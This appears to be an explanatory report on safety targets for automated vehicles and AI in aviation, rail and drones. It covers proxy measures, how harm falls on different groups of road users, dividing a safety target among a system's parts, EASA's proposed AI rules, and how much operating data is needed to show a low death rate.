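A stand-in for harm, such as hard braking, is most likely to fail when a company's approval depends on it. Suppose a fleet brakes hard 1,000 times a month, and 100 of those stops prevent a collision. The developer adjusts the software to brake hard only when it is more certain of an obstacle. Hard braking falls to 400 times a month, a 60% improvement on the safety measure, but the software now fails to make 5 of the 100 stops that prevented collisions, so there are five more collisions a month.

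Hard braking was a useful signal because drivers did it in dangerous situations. The developer has removed some of the hard braking without reducing the danger. Most of the drivers Li and colleagues studied presumably had no reason to keep their hard-braking count down, so the results can't show how well the link would hold if they had.

Some of the reduction in hard braking may be a real improvement, because needless braking can cause rear-end collisions. To check, a regulator could pair hard braking with a measure that would get worse if the vehicles were simply tuned to brake less, such as how close they come to pedestrians. It should also keep checking both measures against actual injuries.

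### A lower total with more injured pedestrians

In a hypothetical city, traffic injures 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. After an automated fleet replaces the human drivers, the figures are 50 and 26. Total injuries have fallen by 24%, from 100 to 76, but pedestrian injuries have risen by 30%.

Changing the weights would hardly help the pedestrians. The weighted total would rise only if one injured pedestrian counted for more than five injured occupants, and few people would defend that weighting. Waymo's cars don't fit this pattern, since they also had fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. But a developer could reduce occupant injuries while increasing pedestrian injuries by tuning the software for a smooth ride, which suits the passengers and leaves less room for error at crossings.

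The German ethics commission's vaccination argument holds for someone who rides and walks an average amount and is therefore safer overall, but not for a child who walks to school and never takes a robotaxi.

### Koopman and Widen's case against net risk

Koopman and Widen argue that a net reduction in deaths is the wrong main criterion for automated vehicles. One practical reason is that robotaxi companies had driven too few miles to demonstrate such a reduction. Human drivers cause about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom, while the companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each when the paper appeared. Waymo has since passed 271 million, so the objection is now weaker for Waymo. It still applies to every newcomer, and it is unclear how many of the old miles should count after a major software update.

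A lower total can also give the AI credit for a safety gain that comes from something else, which they call a "risk subsidy". In their example, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but all of the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car is more dangerous with the automated driver on than with a human driving. They cite an analysis by Goodall, a transport researcher, in which early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

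Their main objection concerns who gets hurt, and how. They ask readers to imagine that road deaths halve but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining one happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. They also quote Goodall's remark that a vehicle may be unacceptable if it kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it saves 900 lives overall.

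Courts judge what a driver did in a particular crash, and a good record doesn't excuse running a red light. Tesla had to recall cars whose software rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and the US road safety regulator has not historically based recall decisions on a vehicle's net effect on harm.

Koopman and Widen don't abandon the total. They treat a net improvement as necessary but insufficient, and in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* they define acceptable safety as meeting a whole set of constraints. For the groups of people affected, the constraints would look like this:

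R(everyone, with AI) ≤ R(everyone, without AI)

R(group, with AI) ≤ R(group, without AI), for every group

An expert group advising the European Commission had already recommended something similar in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). As Koopman and Widen summarise it, no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

This works like *no worse hazard*, but divides harm by victim instead of by cause, so the result again depends on how finely the harm is divided. Koopman and Widen already list many groups, including road workers, cyclists, the elderly, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing.

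### The cost of refusing a net gain

The strongest reply is that refusing a net gain also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, automated cars go on sale in the US in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

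These results depend on the cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra herself thought the best date was probably somewhere between the two extremes, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a self-driving company at the time and said he had no influence on the work.

Doctors have made a related argument. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a New York Times essay in which a neurosurgeon compares driverless cars to a treatment that works so well in a trial that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports on a letter in which doctors ask states and cities to allow deployment where the data support it, and ask for standardised crash reporting from every company. Zipper (2026), in Bloomberg, is sceptical of the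 implication that regulations that slow robotaxis are effectively killing people.

The medical comparison is weakest on how benefits and harms are distributed. If a drug helps most patients but harms those with kidney disease, doctors can withhold it from them, but pedestrians can't opt out of a robotaxi's route.

Still, in the invented city, each year without the fleet means 24 more injuries in total, with 30 more injured occupants and six fewer injured pedestrians. Waiting three months for the developer to fix the pedestrian problem would mean about six more injuries overall, and waiting five years would mean 120. RAND's model compares early deployment with waiting for near-perfection, which is much more than Koopman and Widen ask for, so it is of little use for judging a three-month delay.

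A regulator also has options between approval and refusal. It could require lower speeds near crossings, or keep the fleet off the busiest shopping streets until pedestrian injuries fall. HSE takes a similar approach to scaffold fans. Refusal makes sense only if such measures fail and the harm to pedestrians is grave, because it means accepting 30 injured occupants to avoid six injured pedestrians.

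### Britain's draft principle 6

Principle 6 of Britain's draft safety principles tries to address this problem by stating that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". According to the Department for Transport, 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Some of those who disagreed thought that fairness had nothing to do with road safety, or that the UN rules already covered it.

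It is unclear what an increase in risk must be disproportionate to. A rise of 30% looks large compared with the risk that pedestrians faced before, but six more injured pedestrians may look proportionate when weighed against 30 fewer injured occupants. The words "for all" suggest that no group should be worse off, and the Department for Transport writes that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. But "disproportionate" implies that some increases are allowed.

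The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), and Parliament must approve the principles before they take effect. The government has declined to set a numerical target for overall safety, and the draft principles contain none for individual groups either.

A numerical version would need a limit for each group:

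R(group, with AI) ≤ (1 + m) × R(group, without AI)

Here m is the largest proportional increase the regulator will tolerate. If m is 10%, the invented city could have up to 22 injured pedestrians a year, so the fleet would fail with 26. If m is zero, the rule becomes Koopman and Widen's constraint.

The limit on acceptable risk can differ between users and other people. For automated driving on German motorways, Junietz and colleagues suggest accepting up to 8.6 deaths a year per million users, who choose the risk and benefit from it, but only 0.25 a year per million other road users from the new risks that automation brings. As automated vehicles become more common, other people meet them more often, so each vehicle has to become safer to keep the total risk within that limit.

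Each group also needs enough data. If the true pedestrian rate were still 20 injuries a year, chance alone would produce 26 or more in about one year out of nine, so one year of data isn't enough to show that the fleet has made things worse for pedestrians. A fall in the total from 100 to 76, however, would be very unlikely by chance. After four years at the same rates, 104 pedestrians would have been injured against an expected 80, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

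Smaller groups of road users might never provide enough incident data. British respondents worried about whether the vehicles would recognise wheelchair users, horse riders and small children. Several asked for incident data split by type of road user, but even a large fleet may injure too few horse riders for the figures to be meaningful. For such groups, a regulator would learn more from testing how reliably the vehicles detect them, and at what distance. These tests have the usual weaknesses of leading measures, but the regulator would not have to wait for injuries.

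### Harms that rarely enter the count

Some harms are missing from crash statistics. According to Koopman and Widen, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Cars stopped in the way of emergency vehicles or drove into emergency scenes, and one dragged downed power lines along the street. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person. But if a patient died because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death would appear in the hospital's records but not the robotaxi's. Eleven of the incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls, so this harm may be unevenly distributed too.

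A car that stops whenever its software is unsure can have an excellent crash record and still harm patients by blocking ambulances. To count that harm, a regulator would need a log of each blockage and the minutes lost, plus an estimate of how a minute's delay affects a patient.

Ordinary delay is harder to classify. Nolte and colleagues treat mobility as a value that developers have to balance against physical safety, since an overly cautious vehicle is of little use. Few people would call ten minutes in a traffic jam an injury, and including delay in the safety total would let a developer offset injuries with faster journeys. It is probably better to report delay separately, except where it holds up someone who needs urgent help.

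Any measure that relies on past counts can miss the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one fleet kills one person every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people but otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, but the second fleet has about a 90% chance of having no deaths in its first ten years, in which case it would look perfectly safe.

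Cars that share software can all fail at once, which human drivers rarely do. Koopman and Widen give the examples of a faulty update and a power cut that disables traffic lights. In San Francisco, a line of robotaxis stopped in the street, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network. An earthquake could stop robotaxis across a whole city just when fire engines needed the roads.

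Since nobody can estimate such risks from a few years of crash data, Koopman and Widen suggest rules of behaviour instead. These could require a car to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates, and to avoid any street where another robotaxi is already stuck.

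## Dividing a safety target among the parts of a system: aviation, rail and drones

A limit on deaths per hour applies to a whole aircraft or vehicle, but engineers design and test its parts, such as brakes, cameras and programs, so someone has to work out how often each part may fail without the whole exceeding the limit. Aviation authorities use the term "target level of safety" for the maximum accident or fatality rate of a whole activity, and they have decades of practice in dividing up such targets. The method works well for hardware, less well for ordinary software, and least well for machine learning.

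### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

For large aircraft, the usual limit on a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. That figure is based partly on accident records and partly on a guess.

Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance for aircraft designers, treats it as reasonable that new designs should do no worse. This is a no-less-safe rule with existing aircraft as the baseline. But nobody could check a design against the total without first analysing every system on the aircraft numerically. European regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely, and gave each an equal share:

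10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If an aircraft actually has 300 such conditions, each could meet its own limit while the total came to three times the target. The total is easy to overlook even with 100 conditions. If an aircraft type flies 50 million hours over its lifetime, a particular failure at its limit has about a 5% chance of ever occurring, but with all 100 at their limits, the expected number of accidents would be five.

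The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), aircraft were acquiring more and more functions whose failure could destroy them, and the agency wanted to stop this from making catastrophic accidents more likely. Designers now work with limits that become stricter as the effects get worse:

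| Effect of the failure | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

Under the US rule, which the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must also not result from any single failure. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail on any one flight, however reliable it is.

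The FAA also does not use probabilities where nobody can calculate them. An aircraft may need its evacuation equipment in so many situations that the agency could not define scenarios for a calculation, so it accepts particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### A worked allocation

Suppose a driverless shuttle has to stay below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the figure in the footnote to the EU's vehicle regulation. Its designers identify ten hazards and allow each an equal share, 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

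One hazard is hitting somebody who crosses the shuttle's path. Such conflicts occur 0.1 times an hour, or once every ten hours. If the software fails to detect the person, the result is fatal one time in ten. Writing p for the share of conflicts that the software misses:

0.1 × p × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁸, so p ≤ 10⁻⁶

The software may miss at most one crossing conflict in a million. The shuttle would need ten million hours to encounter a million conflicts, so test drives alone could hardly confirm that the software stays within this limit.

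The designers then add an emergency brake with its own radar, which fails to stop the shuttle one time in 100. If its failures are independent of the software's, a death now requires both to fail:

0.1 × p × 0.01 × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁸, so p ≤ 10⁻⁴

A cheap brake has made the software's task a hundred times easier, since it may now miss one conflict in 10,000.

A requirement for a part holds only for the operating conditions assumed in calculating it. If the operator moves the shuttle from a quiet suburb to a city centre with one crossing conflict an hour, the limit on p becomes ten times stricter, even though the software and brake are the same. The designers could also divide the budget unequally. Giving crossing conflicts half of it would make that limit five times looser and leave the other nine hazards with about 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ each. The budget includes nothing for an eleventh hazard that nobody thought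 of.

### When one cause defeats both protections

The hundredfold gain depends on independence, which is often the weakest assumption in the calculation. Heavy rain might hide a pedestrian from the cameras and confuse the radar as well. Suppose that 10% of the software's misses happen in conditions that also defeat the brake, and that in the other 90% the brake still fails one time in 100. The share of misses that the brake does not catch is then

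0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

and the limit becomes

0.1 × p × 0.109 × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁸, so p ≤ about 9 × 10⁻⁶

The brake now relaxes the software's limit by a factor of nine instead of a hundred. A better brake would hardly help, because even one that never failed on its own would only relax the limit to 10⁻⁵. Reducing the overlap from 10% to 1% would relax it to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If the same rainstorm could make both of an aircraft's protections fail, and people would die as a result, the design might breach the single-failure rule however improbable the failures are. This matters for machine learning because two neural networks trained on similar images may well fail on the same inputs, and the second network would then add less protection than its error rate suggests.

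The second protection is often a person. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly counter a flight-control function that one faulty sensor could set off. Two crews did not regain control, and 346 people died in the crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them, and the agency did so in its 2024 guidance.

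### Drones: the risk to people on the ground

A drone with nobody aboard can crash into an empty field without hurting anyone, so a limit on crashes would be a poor measure of harm. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS, limits deaths instead. Its target for uninvolved people on the ground is 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour, which JARUS chose to keep the risk comparable with that from crewed aviation. In simplified form:

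losses of control per hour × expected deaths per loss of control ≤ 10⁻⁶

If one loss of control in 10,000 would kill somebody, as might be true over farmland, the drone is allowed to go out of control once in 100 flight hours. Over a town, where one in 100 might be fatal, the limit is once in 10,000 hours. Operators normally skip this calculation and look up a risk class based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. They then adjust the class for protections such as a parachute and combine it with the risk of hitting other aircraft. The result is one of six levels, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone's design, the operator's procedures and the crew's training.

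The target is an hourly rate, so more flying means more deaths even if the target is met. A city with 100 delivery drones in the air day and night would log 876,000 flight hours a year. At the SORA limit, those drones would kill nearly one person a year, before subtracting any deaths avoided by having fewer delivery vans.

Drone designers divide targets among parts just as aircraft designers do. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) assumes a flight computer that fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour and a target of 10⁻⁷. A separate monitor has to catch the computer's failures, and the monitor's own hardware may fail unnoticed 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If C is the share of failures that it catches:

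10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷, so C > 0.9991

The monitor must catch more than 99.9% of the flight computer's failures. If the computer failed only 10⁻⁶ times an hour, catching 91% would be enough. The proposed design puts the monitor on physically separate hardware, so whatever stops the flight computer is less likely to stop the monitor too.

### Rail: three ways to accept a risk

EU railway law does not insist on a calculation. Under Implementing Regulation 402/2013, anyone who makes a significant change to the railway can show in any of three ways that the risk from a hazard is acceptable:

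- by following recognised codes of practice that control the hazard;
- by comparing the change with a similar reference system that has proved safe in use and would still qualify for approval;
- by estimating the risk explicitly.

The second way resembles France's GAMAB rule. For the third, a 2015 amendment added design targets for technical systems. If the failure of a function could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the target is at most 10⁻⁷. A designer who meets the target doesn't have to reduce that risk further. However, the target covers random hardware failures, and the designer must control design mistakes through safety and quality processes of matching strictness.

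Most ordinary railway changes can rely on the first two ways. But few established codes cover a neural network that detects people on the track, and it has hardly any approved predecessors. Its developer will therefore probably need an explicit estimate, which is the hardest of the three to produce for machine learning.

### Air traffic services: as safe as before, with exceptions

Aviation's closest equivalent to a no-less-safe rule is point ATS.OR.210 of Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which applies when an air traffic services provider changes its equipment, procedures or staffing. The provider must set safety criteria for the change that, if met, predict that the system "will be as safe as it was before the change".

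The same sentence contains two exceptions that weaken the rule. A provider may accept a temporary reduction in safety if it argues that a future improvement will offset it, and a permanent reduction if it argues that the reduction "has other beneficial consequences". The wording does not require those consequences to benefit safety, so a provider could try to justify software that lets an airport land more aircraft per hour at a slightly higher risk.

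The criteria, taken together, must also ensure that the change does not create an unacceptable risk, and they must support safety improvements whenever reasonably practicable. Plateaux (2020), writing for France's civil aviation technical service in *L'application du règlement d'exécution (UE) 2017/373 IR ATM/ANS*, reads the requirement on unacceptable risk as an absolute limit that applies even when a provider relies on an exception. An air traffic service therefore has to pass a comparison, or justify failing it, and also stay within the absolute limit. The previous EU regulation had only the absolute limit.

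Providers disliked the comparison when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed it. Some objected that no existing method could measure the level of safety objectively, so nobody could say whether it had stayed the same. France's air navigation service called the idea academic. EASA kept the comparison but moved it, and allowed changes that slightly increase risk if they stay within the overall budget.

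The providers' objection is strongest for new technology. According to Plateaux, a comparison alone may be enough for simple changes that bring no new risks, if the old system was safe enough. An AI tool would usually bring new risks, such as a controller trusting a wrong prediction, and would then probably need an absolute assessment as well.

Providers may also use substitutes for risk that EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017) calls proxies, such as runway incursions, false alerts and the time controllers spend looking down at their screens. A proxy must have a justifiable causal link to harm, be measurable, and be separate enough from other proxies to be treated on its own. EASA acknowledges that proxies provide no common unit of risk. If an AI tool halves the number of runway incursions but makes controllers look down for longer, somebody therefore has to weigh one effect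 against the other.

### Why regulators grade the work

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit fails by running many identical ones until some break. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in a program produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances arise, and those circumstances may be so rare that no practical test would include them. Testing a single copy of a program for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years.

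Aviation therefore treats software differently. Its main software standard, DO-178C, deliberately avoids failure probabilities, as Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Instead, software gets a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much the developer must do to find and remove mistakes. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. At level A, the developer must trace requirements down to the code, have independent people check much of the work, and show by testing that every condition in every decision can affect the outcome.

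The main argument for this approach is that an inspector can check all this before the aircraft flies. Its weakness is that nobody can convert level A into a failure rate. According to Pai, assurance levels and numerical limits are connected only through severity, because a worse effect calls for both a higher level and a lower limit. The usual fault tree, a diagram for calculating how failures combine, leaves out errors in conventional software. So when a manufacturer shows that a function meets 10⁻⁹, the calculation covers the hardware, and the manufacturer relies on the development process for the software. Airliners' good safety record suggests that this works, though it is hard to separate the effect of careful programming from that of pilot training, maintenance and backup systems.

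### Where machine learning strains the method

In ordinary software, a developer can point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement, but a neural network has no such lines because its behaviour comes from numbers set during training. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report on neural networks in aviation: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

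Pai points out that a trained neural network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to exactly the same image, but the images the camera delivers vary. An analyst can therefore define the network's failure probability as the share of incoming images it gets wrong, and include the network in a fault tree as if it were hardware.

The failure rates allowed for safety-critical parts can at first seem out of reach for AI. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists these rates for four "safety integrity levels", a scale for such parts. For parts in continuous use, they run from 10⁻⁵ per hour at level 1 to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. An extraordinarily good image classifier that makes one mistake in 100 million images would, at ten images a second, make one about every 2,800 hours. Level 1 allows one failure in 100,000 hours.

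But a single wrong image may do no harm if the next one is right. Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Because the pilots are already supposed to look for the sign, a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides this limit among the system's parts, allows for two signs per flight, and gives the sign detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

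The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses a share p of images, and each miss is independent of the others:

P(missed sign) = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. If the network misses one image in ten (p = 0.1), the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is well within the limit. The detector reaches the limit at p = 0.124.

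The shuttle's rainstorm problem can also occur within a single component. Successive images of the same sign look much alike, and glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, a network that gets nine images in ten right would miss either all 12 images of a sign or none. It would then fail to detect one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but defends assuming independence as a way to set requirements, not to verify them. Developers would have to test the detector on realistic sequences. That defence holds only if they test complete approaches against the limit of one missed sign in 5,000. A supplier that reported a 10% miss rate on separate images would meet the requirement for the network without showing that the detector was safe enough. Pai's method also leaves out false alarms for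 now, which makes the requirements more lenient than they should be.

### Checking every answer in advance

For some tasks, developers do not need to estimate a failure rate. ACAS X, a new generation of collision avoidance systems, takes its advice from a table that covers possible encounters between two aircraft. The raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can learn the table in much less space, but a wrong answer could send an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

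Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, tested a remedy in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They ran networks on every entry in simplified versions of the table and recorded each error in a small correction table, which the system checks before using the network. The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right. The combined system got every entry right and was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the original for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

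The guarantee covers the points in the table, not the positions between them. The full systems are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. Because the guarantee is only that the network matches the table, any bad advice in the table remains. Most importantly, the method needs a list of correct answers for every possible input, which exists for collision avoidance but which nobody can write for everything a camera might see.

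For tasks without a complete list of answers, the evidence covers only the less demanding assurance levels. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. At levels A and B, where a failure could kill people, standard verification methods are insufficient.

### EASA's proposal for AI

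EASA published its first proposed requirements for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects them to "maintain the current level of safety". In a 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the agency wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

The proposal extends the grading of development work to machine learning. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation training article, quotes EASA as saying that it classifies AI systems by their authority and then adjusts the assurance requirements to their effect on safety, as it does for conventional systems. EASA's scale of authority has three main levels: at level 1, AI assists a person; at level 2, it works with a person and may act automatically under human oversight; at level 3, it acts with little or no human intervention. The same neural network could therefore need much more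 evidence if it steered an aircraft than if it suggested a radio frequency.

The proposal builds on an earlier EASA concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA adds stages for training and checking the model to the usual sequence of requirements, design and tests. Developers must define the operating conditions, put a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data, and show that it behaves stably across those conditions, including unusual cases. Grading still determines how much work a developer does, but part of that work is now measuring performance.

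EASA's proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be, and EASA does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers must train a new version separately and introduce it through a controlled change.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go further. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and that "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Applied strictly, the objection to black boxes could rule out most neural networks, even ones whose answers engineers have checked one by one.

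The limit on criticality can keep AI out of the functions where a mistake would kill people, which are also those where a better system could save the most lives. EASA's caution is still reasonable, because without accepted verification methods for levels A and B, a developer would find it very hard to prove that such a system did not increase total harm. The case for the limit will weaken as verification methods improve, so EASA should review the limit regularly.

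None of this is settled law yet. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general requirements into the rules for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. The project's terms of reference list the air traffic regulation among the texts to amend. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work did not mention a second proposal, but it listed a new draft of the concept paper that adds level 3 systems and AI that learns by trial and error. EASA took comments on that draft until 12 August. The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft was still a draft in October, with publication planned for 31 December 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

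## How much evidence shows that a system is no less safe

EASA currently keeps AI out of the most critical aircraft functions because engineers have no accepted way to verify it there. Engineers could run a system and count how often it causes harm, rather than inspect its design. The rarer the harm, the longer this takes, and for deaths it can take longer than any test programme lasts.

### What a clean record proves

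Suppose a driverless fleet has operated for n hours without killing anyone. Its true death rate may still be above zero, since a dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. If deaths occur independently of one another at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3 (2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). If the true rate were above 3/n, a record with no events would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% confidence upper bound on the rate.

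To support a claim of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the indicative figure in the EU's vehicle regulation, a fleet needs 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death. A pilot fleet of 100 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would take 82 years. If one person dies during the test, the upper bound on the death rate after n hours rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, so the fleet needs 47 million hours. With three deaths, it needs about 78 million.

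A record with no events becomes convincing once the baseline would have produced about three over the same exposure. Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in three of its cities up to June 2026, but the strength of this evidence differs by city. Rates in the table are per million miles.

| City | Million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Human rate | Upper bound on Waymo's rate (3/n) |
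|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the bound is 70% below the human rate. In Atlanta, it is above the human rate, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers could easily have had the same clean record. Austin narrowly passes. Many researchers prefer a two-sided 95% interval, which raises the bound to 3.7/n, and Austin would then just fail.

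The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant. Hours driven in dry weather provide little evidence of how safe a fleet is in snow. If the developer changes the software halfway through, the earlier hours are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different system.

### How many miles driverless cars need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American traffic. That rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

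The number of miles needed depends on the confidence level and the type of harm. At 99% confidence, the cars would need to drive about 420 million miles without a death. At 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, they would need about 64 million. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

These distances are minimums, because any real fleet will eventually kill or injure someone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that its death rate, though not zero, is lower than the human rate:

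n = r(AI) × [(z₁ + z₂) / (r(human) − r(AI))]²

Here z₁ is 1.645, for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842, for 80% power. Power is the chance that the test detects a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, r(AI) is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and the formula gives more than 11 billion miles. If they are only 5% safer, it gives 215 billion. Even for injuries, demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles.

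The formula's denominator contains the square of the gap between the two rates, so showing a large improvement takes far less driving than showing a small one. The formula is unreliable when only a few deaths would be expected over the mileage it gives, but an exact calculation is possible. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive about 580 million miles to have at least an 80% chance of showing that its death rate is lower.

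Driverless fleets are now approaching such distances. Waymo's cars had covered more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March and 271.3 million by the end of June (Waymo, 2026). That is around 50 million miles in three months, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would cover in a year.

That total nearly matches the 275 million miles, but Waymo does not publish deaths separately. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo could claim a lower rate if its cars had been in none or one, but not if they had been in two. The evidence is already strong for serious and fatal injuries together, since the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 87% below the human rate.

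Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as a known number, although it is an estimate. Waymo argues that estimating the human rate adds little statistical uncertainty, because human drivers cover many more miles. In one of its examples, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles, the uncertainty is nearly the same whether the human figures come from 100 million miles or from billions. Waymo's argument is right about chance variation, but more miles do not correct for unreported crashes.

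Most importantly, Waymo collected this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads, so nobody had it when deciding whether to allow the cars there. Kalra and Paddock expected this problem and recommended pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, along with rules designed from the outset to change as evidence accumulates.

### Failures too rare to test for

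Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A program that just meets this limit fails on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

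The two NASA researchers also examined a possible shortcut. Failures become rarer as programmers find and fix bugs, and a statistician can extend this trend to predict the final version's reliability. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. But the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The trend might also stop well before the 23rd bug.

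Other papers also describe limits to what testing can show. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

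Butler and Finelli put the limit of what testing can measure at about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the same number as the EU's indicative figure for deaths. Large fleets make this level feasible to test because every car runs the same software, so their hours can be added together. At an assumed average of 25 mph, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours. They would reach the 30 million hours needed for 10⁻⁷ after 750 million miles, about two and a half more years at the pace of spring 2026. An aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹ would require three billion hours. Butler and Finelli are therefore still right about the most critical aircraft functions and about any road vehicle not yet in service, but a big robotaxi company can now measure rates that they considered unmeasurable.

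### Why "not shown to be worse" proves so little

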